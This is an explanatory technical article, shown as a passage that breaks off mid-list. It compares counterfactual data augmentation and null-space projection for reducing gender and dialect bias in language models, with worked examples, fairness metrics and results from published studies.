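# Counterfactual data augmentation and null-space projection as ways of debiasing language models: what each changes and what it costs in accuracy

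## Bias in language models and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, from which it learns patterns about people, such as which names go with which jobs and which dialect goes with which tone. Bias here means a systematic difference in a model's outputs between social groups that the task does not justify. Two of the most studied ways to reduce it are counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which trains the model on extra copies of its texts with words such as "he" and "she" swapped, and null-space projection, which removes from the model's internal vectors the directions that reveal a person's gender or race. Either method can reduce accuracy. How much bias a method removes depends on how bias is measured, and the common measures give conflicting results.

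De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, trained classifiers to predict a person's occupation from a short online biography. One classifier correctly labelled 71% of the male surgeons in the test data but only 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in that data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would end up with an even smaller share of women among the candidates. Across occupations, the larger the share of women, the better the classifier did on women relative to men (a correlation of 0.85).

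### The parts of a classifier

The main task is to predict the occupation. Gender is the protected attribute, a property of a person that should not affect the model's decisions.

A classifier computes with numbers, so it first turns the biography into a vector of numbers, called a representation or embedding. The simplest kind, a bag of words, has one position for each word in the vocabulary, set to 1 if the biography contains that word and 0 otherwise. The surgeon figures above come from a classifier that uses a bag of words. BERT, the Google language model used in most of the older debiasing experiments, produces a denser vector whose individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

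Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, the paper that introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), write a neural classifier as

f(x) = W · enc(x)

Here enc is the encoder, the whole network except its last layer, and enc(x) is the representation of text x. W is the final classifier, a matrix with one row of weights per occupation. The dot product of each row with enc(x) is the score for that occupation, and the model predicts the occupation with the highest score. Information about the person can affect the prediction only through enc(x).

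To address the surgeon problem, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from the biographies. Accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps between men and women shrank, but they remained large for some occupations. To find out why, the team trained classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed biographies, using a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The predictions were right 65.5% of the time with a bag of words and 68.2% with a recurrent neural network, compared with 50% for guessing. The words that indicated gender included "women", "husband" and "mother".

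Such words are proxies, which are features that correlate with a protected attribute but are not the attribute itself. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argued that ignoring a protected attribute fails for this reason. Proxies also affect newer models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line to anonymised résumés about an alumni group, either from a historically Black institution such as Morehouse College or from a mostly white one such as Emory University. That line biased the hiring decisions of large language models. A proxy can also have more effect than an explicit cue. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), writing style associated with one gender changed models' answers, while a male or female name at the end of the message had almost no effect.

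### Encoding an attribute and using it

To check whether a model's vectors encode gender, researchers train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from them. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested for race in the same way, using a network they had trained only to classify tweets as positive or negative. Their probe predicted the tweet author's race, as estimated from dialect, with 64.5% accuracy. The encoder retained this information even though race did not help it predict sentiment, since the training data had equal numbers of tweets for every combination of the two.

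A probe's success does not show that the sentiment classifier used race. According to Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*, the main limitation of probes is that they find correlations between a model's representations and a property, but the model may never rely on that property.

A model can encode gender without using it. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, s and g, where s measures how much surgical vocabulary a biography contains and g is +1 for men and −1 for women. A probe can read gender perfectly from g. If the final classifier scores "surgeon" as 2s + 0·g, the score does not depend on gender. If the score is 2s + 0.5·g, the model uses gender, and a woman needs an s half a point higher than a man's to get the same score.

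Real networks show both patterns. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove one grammatical property at a time from BERT's vectors, then tested whether BERT could still predict words. A probe detected whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that property barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe detected fine-grained part of speech with similar accuracy, 89.5%, but removing it cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Part of that drop came from the number of directions removed, since INLP deleted 585 and deleting 585 random ones lowered accuracy to 56.5%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property reduced word prediction accuracy.

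Gender information encoded in a model can be harmful even when the model's outputs look fair, as evidence from retraining shows. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) describes models that scored low on bias in their outputs while gender remained easy to extract from their vectors. Retraining only the classification layer brought the bias back, so the paper calls such debiasing superficial.

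Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, report something similar in more recent models. They found a direction in the models' activations that separates statements by experts from statements by novices, and measured how far a user's message pointed along it. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, users who described themselves as White or Black scored higher than those who described themselves as Hispanic or Asian. The visible behaviour the study tracked, the reading level of the answers, varied little with race and gender. But in a hiring task, pushing the activations along that direction raised the share of candidates the model accepted from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%. The direction can therefore change decisions even where ordinary use shows no disparity.

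### Three measures of fairness

Y is a person's true occupation, Ŷ is the predicted occupation and G is gender. The small examples use 100 biographies of men, 20 of them surgeons, and 100 of women, 10 of them surgeons.

**Demographic parity** requires the classifier to predict an occupation equally often for both groups:

P(Ŷ = y | G = female) = P(Ŷ = y | G = male)

Demographic parity requires a classifier to label the same share of men and women as surgeons. Suppose 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women are surgeons. A classifier that labels 15 men and 15 women as surgeons satisfies parity, while one that makes no mistakes misses it by 10 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues object that when the true outcome correlates with the attribute, here gender, parity rules out the perfect predictor and so requires a loss of accuracy. They also point out that parity permits careless selection in one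 group. For example, only 5 of the 15 women labeled as surgeons could be real surgeons.

Measures close to parity remain in use. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) gave 16 open language models the biography task and compared the distributions of occupations predicted for men and women, using total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, reached 47.1% accuracy with a distance of 28.3%. Even a perfectly accurate model would not score zero, because the distribution of occupations in the data differs between men and women.

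**The TPR gap** compares only people who truly belong to a class. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of them whom the model recognises:

Gap(y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = female, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | G = male, Y = y)

The TPR gap for surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data is 54.5 − 71 = −16.5 percentage points. A perfect classifier has a gap of zero in every class, which is the main attraction of the measure. It is the many-class version of Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity. In the small example, the classifier labelled 15 men and 15 women as surgeons, which meets demographic parity exactly. If it was right about 14 of the men and 5 of the women, it recognised 70% of the male surgeons and 50% of the female ones, a TPR gap of −20 points.

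With 28 occupations there are 28 gaps, and papers usually combine them into a root mean square (RMS) over the set of classes C:

RMS = √( (1/|C|) · Σ Gap(y)² )

Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling. Gaps of −0.165, +0.10 and +0.02 have a plain average of −0.015, which looks almost perfectly fair, but an RMS of 0.112. The RMS also gives every occupation the same weight, however few people are in it, so noise in small occupations raises the score. The two summaries can differ widely. On a cut-down version of the biographies, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) lists an overall TPR gap of 6.05 points for Llama-3.1, Meta's open model, and an RMS of 28.50. Papers also define the score differently. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) averages the squared gaps without taking the square root, so a uniform gap of 0.1 gives a score of 0.01.

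**Counterfactual consistency** asks about single texts. Swap the gender words in a biography and the prediction should stay the same. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, state the general form, where x′ is any swapped version of x and ε is a tolerance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Their example is a toxic comment classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, a difference of 0.96. For a classifier that outputs a label, the natural measure is the share of predictions that change. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that swapping pronouns and titles and deleting first names changed 5.5% of predictions with a bag of words, 12.2% with averaged word embeddings and 4.6% with their recurrent network.

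Such a test covers only the words on the swap list. It shows what the classifier would predict if the biography used the other pronouns, but a woman with the same career might have written a different biography. Some pairs should not get equal predictions. Garg and colleagues note that "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not.

A classifier can easily pass this test and still have a large TPR gap. Suppose it ignores all gender words and labels someone a surgeon whenever the biography contains "orthopaedic", which appears for 16 of the 20 male surgeons and 5 of the 10 female ones. Swapping gender words never changes a prediction, but the classifier recognises 80% of the men and 50% of the women. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) produced this result on real biographies by training a bag-of-words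 classifier and setting its weights for gender words to zero. The average effect of a swap became exactly zero for all occupations, but the ordinary TPR gap remained nonzero for most of them.

Conversely, equalising true positive rates across groups can violate counterfactual consistency, which forbids decisions that change because of group alone. Hardt and colleagues equalise these rates by giving each group its own decision threshold, so two applicants with identical scores can get different decisions because of their group.

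### Two recurring datasets

De-Arteaga and colleagues built Bias in Bios from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, kept the 28 most frequent occupations, and removed each biography's first sentence because it states the occupation. The gender label is binary and comes from the biography's wording, mainly its pronouns. Their collection has 397,340 biographies, of which Ravfogel and colleagues could still retrieve 393,423, and most later work uses about that many. The original collection is very uneven, with 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers, so a model that always answers "professor" is right about 30% of the time.

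Accuracy figures on this dataset are not always comparable. Ravfogel and colleagues got 80.9% from BERT's vectors without training BERT further. Chen and colleagues got 95.6%, but they trained BERT on the task and kept the first sentence of each biography with the job title blanked out. Losing one point of accuracy means about 5% more errors in the first setting and over 20% more in the second.

The other dataset consists of tweets. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) matched 59.2 million geolocated tweets to US census areas and fitted a statistical model that links words to the demographics of the neighbourhoods where people used them. The model estimates how closely each tweet's language matches African-American English (AAE). No user reported their race. Blodgett and colleagues stress that not all African Americans speak AAE and not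 all AAE speakers are African American, so "race" in later papers that use these labels means estimated dialect.

To turn the tweets into a sentiment classification task, Elazar and Goldberg kept those identified as African American English (AAE) or Standard American English with over 80% confidence, labeled their sentiment from the emojis, and then deleted the emojis. Ravfogel and colleagues varied the proportion of AAE tweets in each sentiment class. In their 0.8 condition, AAE tweets make up 80% of the positive class and 20% of the negative one. As the proportion went from 0.5 to 0.8, the accuracy of a classifier without debiasing rose from 0.76 to 0.84 and its true positive rate (TPR) gap from 0.19 to 0.45, probably because dialect had become a useful clue to the label. Even a debiasing method that works well should therefore lose some of that accuracy when it removes dialect information.

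### Where the two methods act

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of the training texts with the gender words swapped. Training on both versions changes the model's weights, possibly throughout the encoder and the final classifier, but the procedure for running the model stays the same. CDA directly targets the model's use of gender words to predict a label. Because each text and its copy share a label, those words stop helping the model predict it.

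Projection leaves the training texts and the encoder alone. In the procedure of Ravfogel and colleagues, a fixed matrix P multiplies each vector the trained encoder produces, and only the final classifier gets new weights W′:

f′(x) = W′ · P · enc(x)

Null-space projection targets the information a model encodes about a protected attribute, or at least the part that a linear classifier can detect. Karvonen and Marks apply a related edit to the activations inside large language models while the models run.

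CDA requires a list of words to swap, which is easy to write for English pronouns and much harder for a dialect that differs in spelling and grammar. Projection instead requires texts labelled with the protected attribute. It can remove traces of gender that no one thought to put on a list, including those left by proxies.

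## How counterfactual data augmentation works

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave CDA its name and a formal definition. Take a training set D of texts x with labels y, and a function c that swaps the gender words in a text. The augmented set is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

In practice the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose pairs of words, such as he–she, father–mother and actor–actress. Lu and colleagues picked theirs by hand.
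2. Go through every text and replace each listed word with its partner.
3. Give the swapped text the label of the original. A surgeon's biography keeps the label "surgeon". A language model learns by predicting words and needs no labels, so for language models this step drops out.
4. Add the swapped copies to the originals. A variant called substitution instead replaces about half of the originals with their swapped versions.
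5. Train on the result. This can mean pre-training (the first phase, in which a model learns to predict words in general text), a further round of pre-training for an existing model, or fine-tuning on labelled examples of the main task.

### Swapping one biography

Most of the difficulty is in step 2. Suppose the training set contains this biography, with the label "surgeon":

> Mary trained in Boston. Her patients trust her, and she returned to the operating theatre two months after she gave birth.

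A list that pairs "she" with "he" and "her" with "his" turns "Her patients trust her" into "His patients trust his", because "her" corresponds to both "his" and "him". Lu and colleagues use part-of-speech tags to distinguish the possessive "her" from the object "her".

The name is harder to handle than the pronouns. Lu and colleagues leave a gender word alone if it refers to the same person as a proper noun, so that Queen Elizabeth does not become King Elizabeth. Under that rule Mary's biography does not change, because every pronoun in it refers to Mary, and the "counterfactual" copy is a duplicate. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *It's All in the Name* that this can make bias worse. Their example is "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive". The rule puts that sentence into the training data twice, which strengthens the link between "he" and "executive".

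Lu and colleagues' results are consistent with this objection. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and measured how differently it rated occupations after "he is a" and "she is a". Swapping every listed word cut the difference by 85%, but sparing words tied to proper nouns cut it by only 46%. Sparing those words did not improve text prediction either. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better, was 83.39 without CDA, 83.63 when every listed word was swapped and 84.03 when words tied to proper nouns were spared.

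Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired them one to one, matching on frequency and on how strongly each name is associated with one gender. Matching on frequency alone could pair John with Taylor, and then a man called Taylor would become a man called John. If they matched only on gender, James could be paired with the much rarer Sybil, which would then appear mostly in text about men and become a new marker of maleness. They use software that recognises names in context to distinguish Rose the person from rose the flower.

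If Mary's partner is, say, James, the biography becomes:

> James trained in Boston. His patients trust him, and he returned to the operating theatre two months after he gave birth.

The grammar is now right, but the last clause is false of nearly all men, and no word pair can fix that. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that words such as "breastfeed" and "uterus" have no natural counterpart to swap in. This probably does little harm to an occupation classifier, because "surgeon" is still the right label. But a language model learns to produce sentences like the ones it trains on, so it could learn to produce false ones like this.

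Some listed pairs cause their own problems. Lu and colleagues pair "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a word for men, though it is now largely gender-neutral. Their list also pairs "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", so a swap can change the job as well as the gender. Any list of pairs also assumes there are only two genders.

### Replacing texts instead of copying them

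Hall Maudslay and colleagues observe that when augmentation doubles a corpus, almost every word occurs an even number of times, and the text has far fewer distinct words than natural text of the same length. They propose counterfactual data substitution instead, in which each document has a 50% chance of having all its gendered words swapped and is otherwise left unchanged. Treating each document as a whole keeps its pronouns consistent. The corpus also stays the same size, so training takes less time than with augmentation.

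They compared the variants on word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, using a news corpus and Wikipedia. Substitution usually left slightly less bias than duplication, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Swapping names reduced bias much more. They took the words most associated with one gender before debiasing and measured how cleanly those words still separated into a male and a female cluster afterwards. With substitution and name swapping, this separation dropped by 58% on the news corpus and 39% on Wikipedia.

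### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, swapping a single gendered word usually makes the sentence ungrammatical. *El ingeniero experto* means "the skilled engineer", and changing only the noun gives *el ingeniera experto*, in which the article and the adjective are still masculine. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents a version of CDA for such languages. The method first parses the sentence to find each word's base form and its grammatical links to other words, then changes the gender of one noun. A statistical model determines which of the linked words must change to agree with the noun, and a second model generates the new word forms.

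The method got about 90% of word forms right in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, compared with sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. It has difficulty with phrases like *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and writer"), where it may change *ingeniero* but not *escritor* because it has no information that both words refer to the same person.

Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on original text, on text with crude swaps and on text from their own method. For example, the model trained on original Spanish text preferred the masculine version of "the good engineer" to the feminine one by 3.7 on a log scale. Their method reduced this gap to 2.0. With crude swapping, the gap was 3.8 (the paper prints 6.2, but the log-likelihoods it lists differ by 3.8), and the ungrammatical *el ingeniera bueno* became more likely than the correct *el ingeniero bueno*.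 Across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, the method reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

### What the swapped copies change inside the model

In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, about 854 of every 1,000 surgeons' biographies use male words and 146 use female ones. CDA adds a gender-swapped copy of each, making 2,000 biographies, half male and half female. Every other occupation is also split evenly, so the word "she" no longer gives any information about a person's occupation.

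To see what this does to the weights, take a simple classifier that separates surgeons from everyone else. Its score for a biography is m + v·g, where m is the contribution of all the other words, g is +1 if the gender words are male and −1 if they are female, and v is the weight on them. Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right answer a low score. With the standard logistic loss, a surgeon's biography and its swapped copy together contribute

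L(v) = log(1 + e^−(m+v)) + log(1 + e^−(m−v))

This is smallest at v = 0, whatever m is. If m = 1, for example, the pair's loss is 0.627 at v = 0 and 0.675 at v = 0.5. A positive weight on male words lowers the loss on the male version but raises it more on the female version. Every pair's loss is smallest at v = 0, for surgeons and non-surgeons alike, so gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to lower the loss, pushes v towards zero. Without the copies, most surgeons' biographies have g = +1, so a positive v lowers the loss. Lu and colleagues observed this during training, when occupation bias grew as the loss fell but grew much less with CDA.

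In a deep network, the argument applies to the model's outputs but not to its internal vectors. No step of CDA operates on the representation, so the encoder can keep encoding gender without increasing the training loss, as long as the final classifier gives it no weight. In the earlier example with surgical vocabulary s and gender g, CDA changes the score from 2s + 0.5·g to roughly 2s, while the internal vectors can still encode g exactly as before.

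A language model trained on swapped text still needs to represent gender to predict some words. The swapped text is consistent with itself, so after "the woman lost" the next word is still more likely to be "her" than "his". On Wikipedia, a classifier could sort 88.9% of the formerly biased words by gender even with Hall Maudslay and colleagues' best variant.

Unlisted proxies also keep their influence. If a biography mentions a women's college, so does its swapped copy, and both have the same label. Augmentation therefore doesn't change the share of surgeons' biographies that mention the college, and the college remains equally strong evidence against "surgeon". The weight on a proxy can even grow, because the gender words no longer account for any of the correlation with the label that they and the proxy used to share. The same applies to "gave birth" in Mary's biography.

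### Swapping during pre-training

A company that fine-tunes one language model for many tasks would prefer to debias it once, before fine-tuning. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried this with BERT and ALBERT, a related model with far fewer parameters, in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*. They tested two forms of CDA. Two-sided CDA pre-trains a new model on both the original and the swapped sentences, while one-sided CDA gives an existing model extra pre-training on only the swapped sentences.

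One-sided CDA shifted the bias measures further but sometimes overshot, so that the model linked professions to the opposite gender from the one in the original data. This would be expected from the argument about pairs, because swapped sentences alone have the original imbalance in reverse. The outcome depends on when training stops.

Two-sided CDA gave these results for the large version of BERT. The first four rows measure bias, where zero is best, and the last three measure accuracy.

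| Measure | Public BERT | With CDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pronoun resolution: correlation with women's share of each profession | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Sentence similarity: same correlation | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Fill-in words that differ by gender, listed nouns | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Fill-in words that differ by gender, first names | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Pronoun resolution score | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Sentence similarity score | 0.89 | 0.89 |
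| Occupation accuracy, Bias in Bios | 0.87 | 0.87 |

CDA barely reduced accuracy. ALBERT lost about one point on each of the three tasks. But the big improvements in bias were all on tests built from the same kind of gendered words that CDA had swapped. CDA did not swap first names, and the model's associations with them barely changed. In ALBERT they got slightly stronger, from 3.1 to 3.7.

CDA did not reduce bias on Bias in Bios either, a dataset of real biographies full of names and proxies. Webster and colleagues measured how steeply the TPR gap rises with the share of women in an occupation. The slope was 0.29 before CDA and 0.32 after, a difference within the noise. They caution that the dataset's labels contain errors, but this result would also be expected if proxies still influence predictions after CDA.

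Webster and colleagues then checked whether CDA also affects words not on its list. They swapped only names beginning with A to M, and also tested the model on names from N to Z. When the replacement name had a random gender, the score fell from 3.9 to 1.2 on the swapped names and from 2.5 to 2.0 on the others. They take this as a sign that CDA weakens associations with a concept of gender and not just with individual words. But the effect was much smaller on the unswapped names, so a longer list still seems worth having.

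The debiasing also partly persisted through fine-tuning on sentence similarity. Gender correlations grew again, but they stayed lower in the CDA model than in public BERT throughout.

### When the edits cover too little

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied a method related to CDA in which people make a small edit to a text so that its correct label changes. Their main task was natural language inference, which asks whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "the two children are eating something" follows from a picture caption about two children eating pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence makes it contradict the caption. Such pairs are meant to teach a model which words determine the label.

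A drawback of the edited examples is that they train the model to rely only on the words the editors changed. Joshi and He show this first in a linear model. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, useful features centred on y·μᵣ, and spurious features centred on y·μₛ, whose relation to the label may change in new data. An ideal edit shifts all the useful features to match the other class and leaves the spurious ones alone. Each spurious value then appears equally often with both labels, so the best-fitting model gives the spurious features zero weight.

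If the edit changes only some of the useful features, the rest stay the same while the label flips. Like the spurious features, they then appear equally often with both labels, so the model discards them. If all features have unit variance and μᵣ and μₛ have length 1, training on such edits gives a larger error than training without augmentation whenever the edited features account for less than about 77% of the squared length of μᵣ.

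To test this on real text, they sorted human edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a more heavily pre-trained version of BERT, on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half originals and half edits. The baseline was trained on the same number of ordinary examples. The table gives accuracy in percent on test examples of four edit types.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantifiers | Negation |
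| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Each kind of edit helped on its own type and hurt on the other three. This pattern did not hold on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where training on replaced words beat the baseline on every type tested. With the size of the training set held fixed, adding more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI, a different inference dataset. But when Joshi and He used the full mix of edits, RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI, compared with 73.8% after training on ordinary examples. BERT, which had less pre-training, improved from 59.7% to 60.2%.

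The edits also introduced a shortcut. People often created a contradiction by adding "not", so models came to rely more on negation words. On a test designed to detect this reliance, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

These numbers do not carry over directly to gender CDA, because these edits flip the label and gender CDA keeps it. Flipping the label teaches the model to rely on the edited words and ignore the rest, while keeping it teaches the model to ignore the edited words and go on using the rest. An incomplete list of gender words therefore leaves proxies in place rather than making the model discard useful features. The risk to accuracy comes from a list that is too broad. If "tutors" becomes "governesses" and the label does not change, the model learns to disregard a distinction that an occupation classifier may need.

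### Counterfactuals written by models

Since 2024 researchers have increasingly used neural networks to write the counterfactual texts. *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) starts from two common failures of word lists. Lists can mishandle words with several meanings, as when one turned a woman's "Bachelor and Masters" degrees into "Spinster and Mistresses". They can also omit words. Because one list lacked "herself", a sentence about Laura became one about Anthony, who discovered "his passion for programming after teaching herself" a programming language.

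FairFlow builds its own list of word pairs from a single pair such as she–he. A classifier trained on BERT's vectors for those two words finds other gendered words, and a second network generates a partner for each. After these words are swapped in a text, one language model flags words that look out of place and another fills in better ones. The original texts and their corrected versions are then used to train a model that rewrites whole texts.

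Tokpo and Calders tested FairFlow on a version of Bias in Bios with two classes, male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. Ordinary swapping with Hall Maudslay and colleagues' hand-made list reduced the TPR gap from 13.3 to 5.5 points, and FairFlow reduced it to 5.7. FairFlow's texts were more fluent, with a perplexity of 39.9 compared with 43.5 for the swapped ones. A variant that combined the hand-made list with the automatic corrections had the smallest gap, 4.4 points. On a dataset of toxic comments, the automatic list left a gap of 4 points, compared with 1 for the hand-made list.

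Accuracy on the biographies rose from 91.2% without augmentation to 92.5% with word swapping and 92.8% with FairFlow. This is partly because women made up 12% of one class in the training data but 50% in the test data, so a model that relied on gender was bound to lose accuracy in the test. CDA has no such advantage when the test data has the same imbalance as the training data.

Even a fluent swap can leave unwanted information in the text. Plyler and Chi (2025) address this in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* by repeating the augmentation in rounds. The first edits are noisy, but the process converges to a dataset with much less noise, in which the intended signal still predicts the label well and the spurious signals predict it less. On six datasets written by people and two generated by language models, the passages a model selected as grounds for its prediction agreed better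 with those human annotators had marked. This result is evidence about which words a model uses, which CDA is supposed to change, but it does not measure gaps between groups.

In *COBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue that counterfactuals are too similar to their originals, so a model may overfit to them. Their method uses a large language model to break a text into short subject-predicate-object statements. The method then alters the statements that decide the label, swaps the gender words, shuffles or drops some of the remaining statements, and uses the language model to write a new text from the result. Unlike standard gender CDA, it changes the label. With this extra data, BERT's accuracy rose from 91.5% to 95.4% on film reviews and from 82.4% to 91.1% on MNLI.

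The tests of CoBA for gender bias used StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks that count how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50% as the ideal. BERT with additional pre-training on film reviews scored 58.6 and 59.7. When that pre-training included the CoBA texts, it scored 51.4 and 52.0. These improvements are large, but the comparison does not include ordinary CDA, so it is hard to know how much the rewriting adds to the swapping. CoBA still takes its gender words from an existing list, so it does not solve the problem of coverage.

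Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of how crude swapping harms a language model, in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. They argue that swapped sentences are too simple and too unlike the model's original training text, so fine-tuning on them damages its language ability. To fix this, they swap the gender words as usual and then use Llama-3-8B to rewrite each sentence with more context. They discard the 30% of rewrites whose meaning is most uncertain to the model they want to debias.

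The table shows their results for BERT and for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The stereotype score comes from StereoSet. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives a meaningful continuation a higher probability than a meaningless one.

| Training | BERT: stereotype score (ideal 50) | BERT: language score | GPT-2: stereotype score (ideal 50) | GPT-2: language score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
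| None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| Ordinary CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Context-aware CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Ordinary CDA lowered BERT's language ability by more than 11 points and improved its stereotype score by 1.4 points. Rewriting the sentences recovered most of that loss and reduced the bias slightly more. The loss from ordinary CDA is far larger than Webster and colleagues found, but the two set-ups differ a great deal. Webster and colleagues pre-trained from scratch on all of Wikipedia in both versions and measured accuracy after fine-tuning on a task. Parihar and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on a much narrower news corpus and tested their language ability directly. The loss may therefore come less from swapping itself than from further training on a narrow and unnatural set of sentences.

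## How projection and null-space methods work

Every method in this family rests on one small calculation. A linear classifier for a protected attribute such as gender multiplies a representation x by a vector of weights w, and the sign of the result, w · x, is its guess. Take w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), so that w · x = 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. To hide gender from this classifier, subtract the part of x that lies along w:

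x′ = x − (w · x / w · w) w

Since w · w = 25, this gives (2, 1) − 0.4 · (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The classifier's output is now 3·0.8 − 4·0.6 = 0, which favours neither gender.

The null space of the classifier is the set of all vectors for which its output is zero, in this case the line through (0, 0) and (4, −3). The point x′ is the closest point to x on that line, which makes the operation an orthogonal projection. It is also a matrix multiplication, x′ = Px, with

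P = I − wwᵀ / (w · w)

where I is the identity matrix. The same matrix works for every vector, so nobody needs to know a person's gender to apply it.

No later step can undo the subtraction, because different vectors can land on the same point. The vector (5, 5), which equals x + w, also lands on (0.8, −0.6). Any other difference between two texts that lies along w is therefore lost together with gender. In two dimensions, a single projection removes half the dimensions. The base version of BERT has 768, so it loses little information from one projection but can lose a lot from a few hundred. The methods differ mainly in which directions they remove and how many.

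### Directions from word pairs

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, worked with word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Simple arithmetic on those vectors produces the analogy in the title. They wanted to find a single direction that represents gender. The difference between the vectors for one pair of words, such as "she" and "he", is a noisy estimate because words can have other uses. "Man", for instance, also occurs in "oh man!" and as a verb. They therefore took ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and computed the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction that accounts for most of their variation.

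Hard debiasing has two steps. The first, neutralising, takes every word that should be neutral, subtracts its component along the gender direction, and rescales the vector to length 1. Words such as "queen" and "father" keep their gender component. Neutralising also changes how neutral words relate to each other. In the original vectors, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and the gender direction accounts for 67% of its similarity to "softball".

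The second step, equalising, gives paired words such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" the same vector outside the gender direction, and gender components of equal size and opposite sign. If the shared part has length 0.8, for example, the gender components become +0.6 and −0.6, which gives both vectors length 1. "Babysit" is then equally far from both. Equalising can erase useful distinctions, since "to grandfather a regulation" has a meaning that "to grandmother a regulation" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also offer a softer version that balances reducing bias against keeping the vectors similar to the originals.

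BERT gives a word a different vector in every sentence, so it has no fixed vectors for "he" and "she" to subtract from each other. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) adapted hard debiasing to whole sentences, a method usually known as SentenceDebias.

1. List word pairs such as man–woman, or triples such as church–mosque–synagogue for religion.
2. Find natural sentences that contain these words, in sources from Wikipedia to TV dialogue, and swap the words to create matching sentences.
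3. Run all the sentences through the encoder.
4. Find the main directions in which the matching sentences differ, using principal components. The first k of them, v₁ to vₖ, span the bias subspace.
5. Subtract the components along these directions from the vector h of any new sentence: h − Σ (h · vⱼ) vⱼ.

The paper's formula for step 4 first subtracts the average of all male sentence vectors from each male vector, and the average of all female sentence vectors from each female one. Taken literally, this would remove the average difference between the genders before the method looks for it. Subtracting the average of each matching pair, as Bolukbasi and colleagues do, keeps that difference and fits the method's stated purpose.

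Liang and colleagues leave out the equalising step, because nobody can list all the pairs of sentences that would need it.

### Learning the directions: INLP

Both methods depend on people to think of the right word pairs, and gender also leaves traces that people would not think of. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten hand-picked directions from word vectors, a linear classifier could still sort the words by gender bias with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% when they instead removed ten directions learned by INLP.

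INLP needs a set of vectors and a label for each, such as the gender of the person in each biography. It then repeats four steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vectors.
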